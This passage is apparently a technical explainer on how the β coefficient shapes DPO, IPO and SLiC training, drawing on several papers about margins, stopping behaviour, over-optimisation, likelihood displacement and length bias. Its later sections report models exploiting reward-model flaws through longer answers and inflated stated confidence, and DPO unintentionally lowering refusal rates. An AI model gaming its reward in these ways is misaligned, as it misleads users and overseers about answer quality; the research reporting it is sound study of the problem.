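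In the same analysis, the Kimi objective needs a larger β than methods with an unbiased target, because the error from using the average score shrinks as β grows. Cutting the final shortfall in reward to a quarter requires doubling β, which makes each step smaller, so training takes more rounds. This is an argument for stronger regularisation, but only within each round. Nothing in these methods limits how far the policy eventually moves from the original model. This drift matters less when a program checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them.

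## What the coefficient β controls

Guides to DPO disagree about the effect of raising β. An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, said "We ignore the reference model as beta -> 0", which implies that a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says the opposite: "smaller values yield softer updates and tighter anchoring to the reference distribution". The current edition of the TRL manual describes β as controlling "the strength of the preference signal", which could mean either.

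The older TRL sentence describes the optimum, the policy that training would reach if it ran long enough, while He and colleagues describe the size of an update. Their remark about anchoring can hold for a run that stops well before the optimum, but at the optimum the relationship is reversed.

### Where training would end

Suppose that 75% of people prefer answer A to answer B. DPO predicts a preference rate of σ(βΔ), so its loss is lowest when βΔ equals the log-odds of 75%, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. The ideal margin is therefore

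Δ* = ln 3 / β,

which is 11 nats at β = 0.1, 2.2 at β = 0.5 and 1.1 at β = 1. If A and B are the only possible answers and the reference model gives each of them 50%, the best policy chooses A 75% of the time at β = 1, 90% at β = 0.5 and 99.998% at β = 0.1. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.13, 0.37 and 0.69 nats respectively. At the optimum, then, a larger β does keep the policy closer to the reference.

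A margin of 11 nats is less extreme for long answers than for this toy policy. If each answer has 200 tokens, training can produce that margin by raising the log-probabilities of the preferred answer's tokens and lowering those of the rejected answer's tokens by an average of about 0.03 nats per token.

β also depends on how consistent the labellers are. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the preference rate as σ(reward difference / s), where s measures the noise in people's choices. DPO's coefficient is then the KL coefficient divided by s. A KL coefficient of 0.1 with s = 1 and one of 0.2 with s = 2 both give β = 0.1, and the preference data cannot tell them apart. The usual derivation sets s to 1. DPO's β therefore corresponds to the β of an RLHF run only if that run measures reward on the same scale, which it no longer does if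 developers rescale the reward model's scores.

### When every label agrees

The ideal margin between two answers, A and B, is finite only if some labels favour A and others favour B. If every label favours A, the log-odds of preferring A are infinite, so the ideal margin is infinite for every β.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the KL penalty has less effect as preferences become more one-sided. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference rate of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward. The formula for the best policy divides this difference by β, but the result is still infinite for any finite β, so the best policy never gives the rejected answer.

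Preference data often look one-sided even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A and a dataset records three labels for the pair, all three will favour A 51% of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and 20% of the time it favours the worse answer. In those cases, the margin that minimises the DPO loss for the pair is infinite and favours the worse answer.

Because all pairs share the model's parameters, conflicting labels on similar pairs can keep the margins small. But if the model can fit all the labels at once, the loss does not limit how far it moves from the reference model.

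RLHF has the same problem in principle, since the reward differences that best fit the labels are also infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels and gives finite rewards that the KL penalty can balance. This explanation is plausible, but they do not test it.

They tested the main argument on a problem with three actions and no language model. Each pair of actions appears once in the data, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. They trained the policies for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds, and DPO converged to always choosing A at every regularisation strength they tried. This is better evidence than their second example, in which they report that DPO eliminates an action that has never won a comparison. The second dataset as printed contains no comparison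 with that action, in which case the loss would have no gradient on its score.

When all the labels for a pair agree, the margin has no finite optimum for any β, but β still determines the margin at which the gradient becomes small. The predicted preference rate reaches 99% at a margin of 46 nats when β is 0.1 and 4.6 nats when β is 1. A run that stops early can therefore end closer to the reference with a larger β.

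### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a different loss that has a finite target even when the labels agree. They start from a general objective,

maximise E[Ψ(P(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the distribution μ that produced the data, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. (They write τ for β.) If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for RLHF and DPO. The log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference rate from 99% to 99.66% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 75%.

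Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(P) = P instead. The policy then maximises its average win rate against answers from μ, minus the KL penalty. One can derive the loss in three steps:

1. Let w(y) be the win rate of answer y against μ. Using w as the reward in the formula for the best policy gives an ideal margin of [w(y) − w(y′)]/β. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this margin can never exceed 1/β.
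2. Fit the policy's margin to this value by least squares. The win rates are unknown, but a single label I, equal to 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, can stand in for their difference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that minimising the average of (Δ − I/β)² gives the same policy.
3. Count each recorded pair in both orders, which gives (Δ − 1/β)² + Δ². Completing the square turns this into 2(Δ − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

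Dropping the constants leaves

L = E[(Δ − 1/(2β))²].

For a pair whose labels all agree, the target margin is 1/(2β), or 5 nats at β = 0.1. If a fraction p of the labels are for A, the best margin for that pair alone is (2p − 1)/(2β). The table compares this margin with DPO's ideal margin, both in nats.

| Labels favouring A | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
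| 75% | 11.0 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5.0 | 0.50 |

In the earlier example of two answers that start at 50% each, with everyone preferring A, the best IPO policy chooses A 99.3% of the time at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. The best DPO policy chooses A 100% of the time at all three values. The table shows that a β tuned for DPO doesn't carry over to IPO, because the same β gives much smaller margins in IPO.

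The finite target limits the margin between two answers in the data, but it does not constrain answers missing from the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy if the data cover the same answers as the reference model. In their example with one answer missing, infinitely many policies minimise the loss. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), real datasets almost always leave the best policy undetermined in this way, so the KL regularisation fails for IPO too. IPO can also over-optimise in practice, as the next section shows.

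#### Two ways to scale the IPO loss

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues multiply the squared error by β, while *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* and Kruzhilov leave this factor out. The minimum is the same, but the gradients differ. When training starts, Δ is zero and the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is

- −1 for every β, if the loss includes the factor
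- −1/β, if it does not.

Without the factor, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes IPO's first gradient ten times larger, from 10 to 100. The same change makes DPO's first gradient ten times smaller. A learning rate that works for one version of IPO may therefore be far too high or too low for the other.

Hugging Face's older TRL manual described β as the reciprocal of the gap between the log-ratios. Taken literally, that makes IPO's target gap 1/β, twice the value in the derivation. Anyone reproducing an IPO result should check the code for both factors of the formula.

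### How β changes each update

The DPO loss for one pair is log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). From the gradient given earlier, its derivative with respect to the margin is

dL/dΔ = −β σ(−βΔ).

He et al. call β the scale and σ(−βΔ) the saturation term. The derivative has magnitude β/2 when the margin is zero, and the table shows how this magnitude changes as the margin grows.

| β | Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
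| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0048 | 0.0038 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

A larger β gives a larger gradient at first, but the gradient fades at a smaller margin. At a margin of 50 nats, the smallest β gives the largest gradient.

This explains how both descriptions of β can be correct. Suppose again that 75% of labels favour A, and that each update changes the margin by the size of the average gradient. Two runs with different values of β then reach the following margins.

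| Updates | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 11.0 | 2.2 |

The run with the larger β has moved almost four times as far as the other after 10 updates, but less than a quarter as far after 1,000. Dividing β by 10 makes the target ten times more distant and each early update ten times smaller, so plain gradient descent needs about 100 times as many updates to cover the same fraction of the distance. Lowering β to let the policy move further may therefore make it move less, unless the learning rate or the length of training also increases.

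### The point at which a finite run stops

Kruzhilov's August 2026 paper examines how far training gets in practice. In its simple stopping model, updates to a pair no longer matter once the size of the derivative falls below a tolerance τ. This tolerance stands for random variation between batches, the decay of the learning rate and the limited number of updates.

Setting β σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for the margin gives

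Δ_stop = (1/β) ln(β/τ − 1),  for β above 2τ.

The derivative starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. If β is 2τ or less, the derivative starts at or below the tolerance τ and the model predicts no movement, which Kruzhilov calls the dead zone. Above 2τ, the stopping margin rises with β until it reaches 0.278/τ at a β of about 4.6τ. It then falls roughly as ln(β/τ)/β, so a larger β leaves the policy closer to the reference.

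#### The HelpSteer3 experiment

Kruzhilov tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 36,299 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. Training ran for six epochs of plain stochastic gradient descent, with a peak learning rate of 0.0002 for every β. The main comparison used five random seeds. The average final KL divergence from the reference was 0.04 nats per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at β = 0.001, 0.83 at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01. The policy moved further from the reference as β rose to 0.002, but less far at 0.01.

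In a denser sweep, with one to five seeds at each value, the peak fell between 0.0025 and 0.003. The table compares some of the sweep's results with the stopping model at τ = 0.000637, the value that best fits the shape of the measured curve.

| β | Stopping margin in the model | Measured mean margin | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 380 | 122 | 0.83 |
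| 0.0025 | 429 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 437 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 269 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 63 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The model reproduces the rise and fall but overestimates the margins, most of which are about a third of the predicted size. Kruzhilov notes that the formula describes a single pair and does not forecast the average. Even in the dead zone, the policy moved 0.35 nats per token at β = 0.001. Because τ comes from the same sweep the model is meant to explain, the close match in shape is a consistency check rather than a successful prediction.

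The effect of β on the first gradient is better supported. In theory, this gradient should be exactly proportional to β, because all runs start from the same model with a margin of zero. Over a twentyfold range of β, the measured gradient divided by β varied by only about 2%.

A larger β moved the policy further from the reference only at values far below those that most developers use. The KL divergence peaked at a β of 0.003, less than a thirtieth of DPO's original default of 0.1. From there upwards, it fell at every step of the sweep, as the usual account of β predicts. The runs near the peak had also moved extremely far from the reference. At 0.83 nats per token, a 200-token answer is about 166 nats away, whereas Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats in total.

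The peak could occur at a larger β in other runs. In the stopping model, τ is inversely proportional to the learning rate if the noise level stays the same, so a learning rate ten times lower would move the peak from about 0.003 to about 0.03. Kruzhilov ran the dense sweep at only one learning rate, so he did not test this.

All the paper's experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, on models of at most 4 billion parameters. Results may differ for larger models or when training updates all the parameters. The HelpSteer3 sweep measured how far the policies moved but not how good their answers were, so it cannot show which β is best.

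### Why AdamW hides part of the effect

Most developers train language models with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient, m, and of its square, v. Leaving out weight decay, it changes the parameter by

−η m/(√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. Multiplying every gradient by β multiplies both m and √v by β, so β cancels as long as ε is negligible. The saturation term still depends on β, but the scale of the update no longer does.

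The cancellation fails only when β is so small that √v is comparable to ε. Kruzhilov used gradients logged during training to estimate the β at which ε halves the update. At the start of training, this threshold was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Both thresholds fell at least tenfold as the gradients grew.

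AdamW runs on UltraFeedback fit these estimates. With five seeds per setting, policies trained at β of 10⁻⁶ or less stayed near the reference, while those trained at 0.001 clearly learned. The dead zone is therefore unlikely to matter for someone who uses AdamW with β between 0.01 and 0.2. A larger ε would raise the threshold in proportion, and Kruzhilov expects gradient clipping to raise it too.

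### Why losses at different β are not comparable

The DPO loss depends on β and the margin Δ only through their product. A loss of 0.313 means βΔ is 1, which could be a margin of 100 nats at β = 0.01 or 50 nats at β = 0.02. When β is small, the policy can change a great deal while the loss stays close to its starting value of 0.693.

β also changes how heavily the loss penalises mistakes. If the model ranks a pair wrongly by 50 nats, the loss is 0.97 at β = 0.01 and 5.01 at β = 0.1. Choosing β by the lowest validation loss therefore partly favours values that lower the loss through scaling alone, and not only values that produce a better policy.

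Kruzhilov demonstrates the problem with two runs on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.001, the other with twice the β and half the learning rate. The results are averages over four seeds.

| | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Final validation loss | 0.521 | 0.522 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 48.6% | 62.4% |

AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and these win rates are adjusted for length. One policy has moved almost three times as far from the reference as the other and its win rate is 14 points lower, but neither difference can be inferred from the losses. The two runs differ in learning rate as well as β, so the comparison does not show that raising β alone caused the higher win rate.

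The losses do not always match like this. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, two runs with the same product of β and learning rate had validation losses up to 0.03 apart. But whether the losses match or differ, one cannot infer the margin from them without accounting for β.

#### The centred-softplus loss

Kruzhilov proposes subtracting the starting value from the DPO loss and dividing by β:

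L_c = (1/β) log[(1 + e^(−βΔ))/2] = (L_DPO − ln 2)/β.

For any positive β, this centred-softplus loss has the same minimum as DPO, if a minimum exists. Its derivative with respect to the margin is −σ(−βΔ), which starts at −1/2 for every β. In the stopping model, the margin becomes (1/β) ln[(1 − τ)/τ]. The dead zone and the peak therefore disappear, and a larger β always means less movement.

With plain gradient descent, the new loss gives the same updates as DPO if its learning rate is DPO's multiplied by β. For example, a DPO run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.0002 corresponds to a centred-softplus run with a learning rate of 0.000002. Kruzhilov compared these two settings over eight seeds and found AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 54.7% and 55.5%, which, as expected, were not significantly different statistically. Kruzhilov does not claim that the new loss produces better models. Its advantage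 is that developers can change β without changing the size of the first updates.

As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2. This loss pushes every pair apart with the same force, however large the margin is. Kruzhilov trained models at β = 0 and found them less stable than those trained with any positive β.

The centred loss makes differences between runs easier to see, but its scale still depends on β. In a single-seed version of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final centred training losses were −17.5 at β = 0.01 and −9.0 at β = 0.02, whereas the standard losses almost overlapped. But two runs with the same margin of 100 nats would also have different centred losses, −38 at β = 0.01 and −28 at β = 0.02. The margin and the KL divergence are safer to compare across values of β, because neither formula contains β.

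## How training degrades when the constraint is weak

As a policy moves away from its reference model, its answers usually improve at first and then often get worse, even while the training loss keeps falling. Researchers call this over-optimisation. In RLHF, the usual explanation is that the policy exploits errors in a separate reward model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it was unclear whether the same problem would occur.

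### Win rates that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this with DPO, IPO and SLiC, trying seven values of β on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βΔ), which stops pushing a pair of responses apart once their margin Δ reaches 1/β.

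Each model had already been fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts and was then trained for one epoch on 92,000 preference pairs, or about 720 updates. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall pattern across runs is better evidence than the difference between any two runs.

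For all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference increased. Most runs with a small β reached their highest win rate after about a quarter of the epoch, or some 180 updates, then declined as the KL divergence kept growing. The team evaluated only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peak could be earlier or later. Even so, a run can pass its best point before it has seen every pair once, so limiting training to a single epoch is not enough to prevent the decline.

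The smallest model reached much higher KL values than the larger ones at the same settings, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none.

IPO also kept the policies closer to the reference than DPO did at the same β, partly because the same β gives much smaller target margins in IPO. SLiC also stops at a finite margin, yet its results were similar to DPO's. At β = 0.01 that margin is 100 nats, so a finite limit may help only if it is low enough for training to reach.

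The usual training metrics did not track the decline. For DPO and SLiC, the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had little or no relationship with the win rate. For IPO, the relationship was weak, and existed only because larger models did better on both measures. Training loss was no better a predictor of summary quality.

#### The fitted curve

The team fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on reward models,

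R(d) = d(a − b log d),  where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

and a and b are constants. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. This formula halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and a fall, but do not single out this formula.

The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied explicit reward models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising while the large model's score rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. The size of the policy made little difference to over-optimisation, and policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked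 at almost the same KL. In DPO the policy is also the reward model, which may be why the size of the Pythia model mattered so much.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the true score was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the other training settings.

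### Replications

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Gemma 2 2B with DPO and SLiC on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Later studies report over-optimisation in other settings.

- *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used a reward model as the judge of summaries. At β = 0.01, every earlier method it tested over-optimised except one that adds a χ² penalty. The paper's own method, which reweights old data to resemble samples from the current policy, stayed much closer to the reference and avoided the decline.
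- Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs, using DPO and a variant called SquaredPO, whose effective β rises as an answer's probability falls. They report that SquaredPO was more robust to over-optimisation than DPO.
- He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, compared DPO with GRPO on the helpfulness and harmlessness data. As DPO moved further from the reference, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving, but its win rate peaked and then fell.

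In the GRPO run, the learned reward and the win rate rose together throughout. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a clear decline in RLHF when they optimised for longer, so this run does not show that RLHF avoids the problem. At equal, low KL divergence, DPO had higher win rates than GRPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimised, because some algorithms change the policy in ways that barely affect the reward. The low-KL result is still useful to someone who wants the best answers for a given divergence.

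### Why the loss allows bad policies

The earlier example with answers A, B and C showed that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while mostly giving an answer that appears in none of the preference comparisons.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a simpler example, with three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The dataset has two labels, one preferring y₁ to y₂ and the other preferring y₂ to y₁. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, the total loss is

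−log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ),

where Δ is the margin of y₁ over y₂. The loss is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals 2 log 2, or 1.39. Any policy that makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely reaches this minimum. One such policy gives the three answers probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0). Another is (0, 0, 1), which always gives the answer missing from the data. (Strictly, the second policy is a limit of policies such as (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), because the logarithm of zero is undefined.)

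Raising β does not distinguish between these policies, because β only multiplies a margin that is already zero. The RLHF objective does distinguish between them. If all three answers have the same reward and the reference gives each a probability of one third, the RLHF optimum is the reference. The policy (0, 0, 1) receives a penalty of β ln 3.

The general proof writes each labelled pair as a vector q, with +1 for the preferred answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other answer. The pair's margin is then

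Δ = q · (log π − log π_ref).

The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the differences in log-probability between preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. Lowering the log-probability of every labelled answer to a prompt by the same amount therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to any answer outside the dataset. Because that amount can be any positive value, the loss has infinitely many minima. The same argument applies to IPO and SLiC.

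Lowering the probability of both answers by the same factor satisfies the conditions of the proof for any pair, whether or not its labels conflict, although Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggest that conflicting labels help. Conflicting labels matter in DPO only because they keep the ideal margin finite.

Training degrades under a weak constraint because the data doesn't include every possible answer. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO, like IPO, has exactly one optimum if every answer has a positive chance of appearing in the comparisons and a positive probability under the reference model, a condition no real text dataset can ensure.

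#### The tree experiment

The proof shows that bad minima exist, but not that training reaches them. To test whether it does, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues built a small decision tree in which a policy makes three choices in a row, each from three options. This gives 27 possible sequences, few enough to track the probability of every one.

In one experiment, a small recurrent network was fine-tuned on three sequences and then trained on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data, mostly to a few of them. The DPO runs varied widely, as one would expect if many solutions have the same loss, and in some the preferred sequence kept much of its probability.

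Similar trends appeared at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, so a fiftyfold increase in β did not remove the problem. A single pair is an extreme case, however. A large dataset constrains a model more tightly because the model uses the same parameters for all its answers.

One suggested explanation is based on reading the model's logits as Q-values. A state's soft value depends on every possible next token, including tokens that never appear in the data, so with a small β one overestimated token can raise the state's value. This would resemble the overestimation that affects offline Q-learning, but the experiments do not test the idea directly.

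### When preferred answers become less likely

During DPO training, the probability of the preferred answer often falls. The loss can still improve as long as the probability of the rejected answer falls faster.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues argue that some decline is to be expected. For answers sampled from the reference model, the average log-ratio is

E over y from π_ref of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π),

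which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred answers first, so those answers resemble samples from the reference and their average log-ratio should fall. In the team's experiment, the implicit rewards of preferred answers fell after such fine-tuning but stayed above zero without it.

The argument applies to an average, so individual good answers can still become more likely. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the average log-ratio under the best policy at β = 1 is −0.25 nats, but the probability of A, the best answer, rises from 50% to 78%. The argument does not show where the lost probability goes.

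Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rates for summaries against the size of this decline. Win rates again rose and then fell as the decline grew, so falling probabilities alone do not show that a run has failed.

#### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even though the loss is also falling. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

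They showed that both can happen in a very simple setting. They fine-tuned each model to answer with a single token, then used DPO to train it on one prompt with one pair of tokens. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Training preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
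|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of No; Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of No; Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

A shift in probability to variants of the same word, with different capitals or a leading space, is harmless. But training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely. IPO produced similar results, as did models without the initial fine-tuning.

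A model computes a token's logit as the dot product of a vector representing the context and a vector representing the token. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. When the two tokens are similar, this subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and the remaining direction may favour an unrelated or opposite token.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Each token's vector has two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how common it is as a short reply. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). Moving the context vector by that amount changes the logits by 0 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". Starting probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10% become 53%, 0.4% and 46%. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2 nats,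 as DPO is designed to do, but almost half the answers are now "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

CHES = h_w · h_l − ‖h_w‖²,

where h_w and h_l are the sums of the model's context vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The team trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. On the UltraFeedback dataset, groups with higher scores always had larger drops in the probability of preferred answers, while in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the drop.

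#### Harm to refusals and accuracy

Displacement can make a model less safe even when safety is the only aim of training. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark and used DPO to train models to prefer refusals. The models were already fairly safe, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals. Training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The drops on held-out prompts were similar.

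Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop in refusal rate. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. When the team kept more than 15% of the pairs, the refusal rate fell again. This is strong evidence that training on pairs of similar responses can be harmful, although the experiment did not test whether models trained on the filtered data remained helpful on ordinary prompts.

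Maths solutions present a similar risk. A correct and an incorrect solution may share most of their steps, so lowering the probability of the incorrect one can also lower that of the correct one. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of this kind of instability on maths and instruction-following tasks.

One argument that DPO mainly suppresses rejected answers is based on the derivatives of the loss with respect to each answer's probability. As the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, the derivative for that answer grows very large, while the derivative for the preferred answer fades. However, the derivatives with respect to the two log-probabilities are always equal and opposite, so this comparison does not by itself show which answer dominates the parameter updates.

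Their toy experiment gives more direct evidence. They trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. The preferred answers' probability rose at first and later fell, while the probability of the unseen answers grew. The effect was milder when both answers in each pair started with a fairly high probability, as they would if the policy had recently generated them.

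#### A penalty that covers only the data

Pipano and colleagues offer another explanation for why DPO can lower the probability of both answers. They prove that the DPO loss is consistent with the full RLHF objective but also with a flawed version whose KL penalty covers only answers in the dataset. For each of those answers, the penalty is

π(y|x) log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The sum of these terms over all answers is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, but an individual term can be. A term is lowest when the policy gives the answer 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The flawed objective therefore favours making answers in the data less likely. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as any answer in the data, the best policy gives every answer in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. Like the proof of many minima, this result shows what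 the loss allows but does not predict how far a particular run will go.

### Longer answers

Length is one of the easiest features for a model to exploit. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones in two common datasets, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. Yet Pythia 2.8B models trained on these data with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average, and a smaller β led to longer answers.

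The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the reward on answers that the trained policies generated. Checking a model for length bias on its preference dataset can therefore miss the problem.

#### Correcting for length

Park and colleagues subtract λ times the number of tokens from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation then gives

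L = −E[log σ(βΔ + λ(|y_w| − |y_l|))],

where |y| is an answer's length in tokens. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and λ is 0.01, the added term is 1. The pair then starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, so it has less influence on training. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight starts at 0.73.

The length correction's effect on the final policy depends on λ/β. With λ at 0.01, each extra token lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.1 nats at β = 0.1 and by 0.2 nats at β = 0.05. Lowering β without changing λ therefore strengthens the correction.

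The correction brought answer lengths much closer to those of the starting model. At the same β, it had no statistically significant effect on win rates, even though the GPT-4 judge tends to favour longer answers. Ordinary DPO models needed a larger β to produce answers of similar length, and the corrected models had win rates about 20% higher than theirs on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. Controlling length directly therefore worked better than using a strong KL constraint to keep answers short.

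On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, by which time its answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's. The corrected model kept improving over two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers about half as long.

Length is only part of the cause of over-optimisation. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied the same correction to Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries, the win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, and the correction may have made the decline worse. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model and in runs with tighter KL budgets. They suggest that models with limited capacity or a tight KL budget rely more on simple features. If so, a strong constraint may limit how long answers become but make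 length a larger part of what the model learns.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the likelihood of an answer enters the loss. It reports better performance and outputs 10 to 40% shorter than those of existing methods.

#### Biases that reappear elsewhere

Removing one bias can lead a model to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows this in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, trained using GRPO and an explicit reward model, with a penalty subtracted for each token. The table compares results without a penalty to those with the strongest penalty, averaged over four runs.

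| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz | 56% | 41% |

Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change. Training without the length penalty left confidence and quiz accuracy at the original model's level, so the penalty caused the change. According to the paper, the model became more confident because the reward model scores confident answers higher. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. The experiment used GRPO, so it is not direct evidence that DPO's length correction has the same side effect, though the paper's theory covers both.

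The paper also proves that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect this problem, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The same correction, with identical scores on those answers, can succeed with one reference model and introduce a new bias with another. None of 30 published studies on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule this out. The paper recommends sampling answers from the trained policy and measuring their correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, with at least two reference models.

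## Why stronger regularisation should help, and whether KL is the right kind

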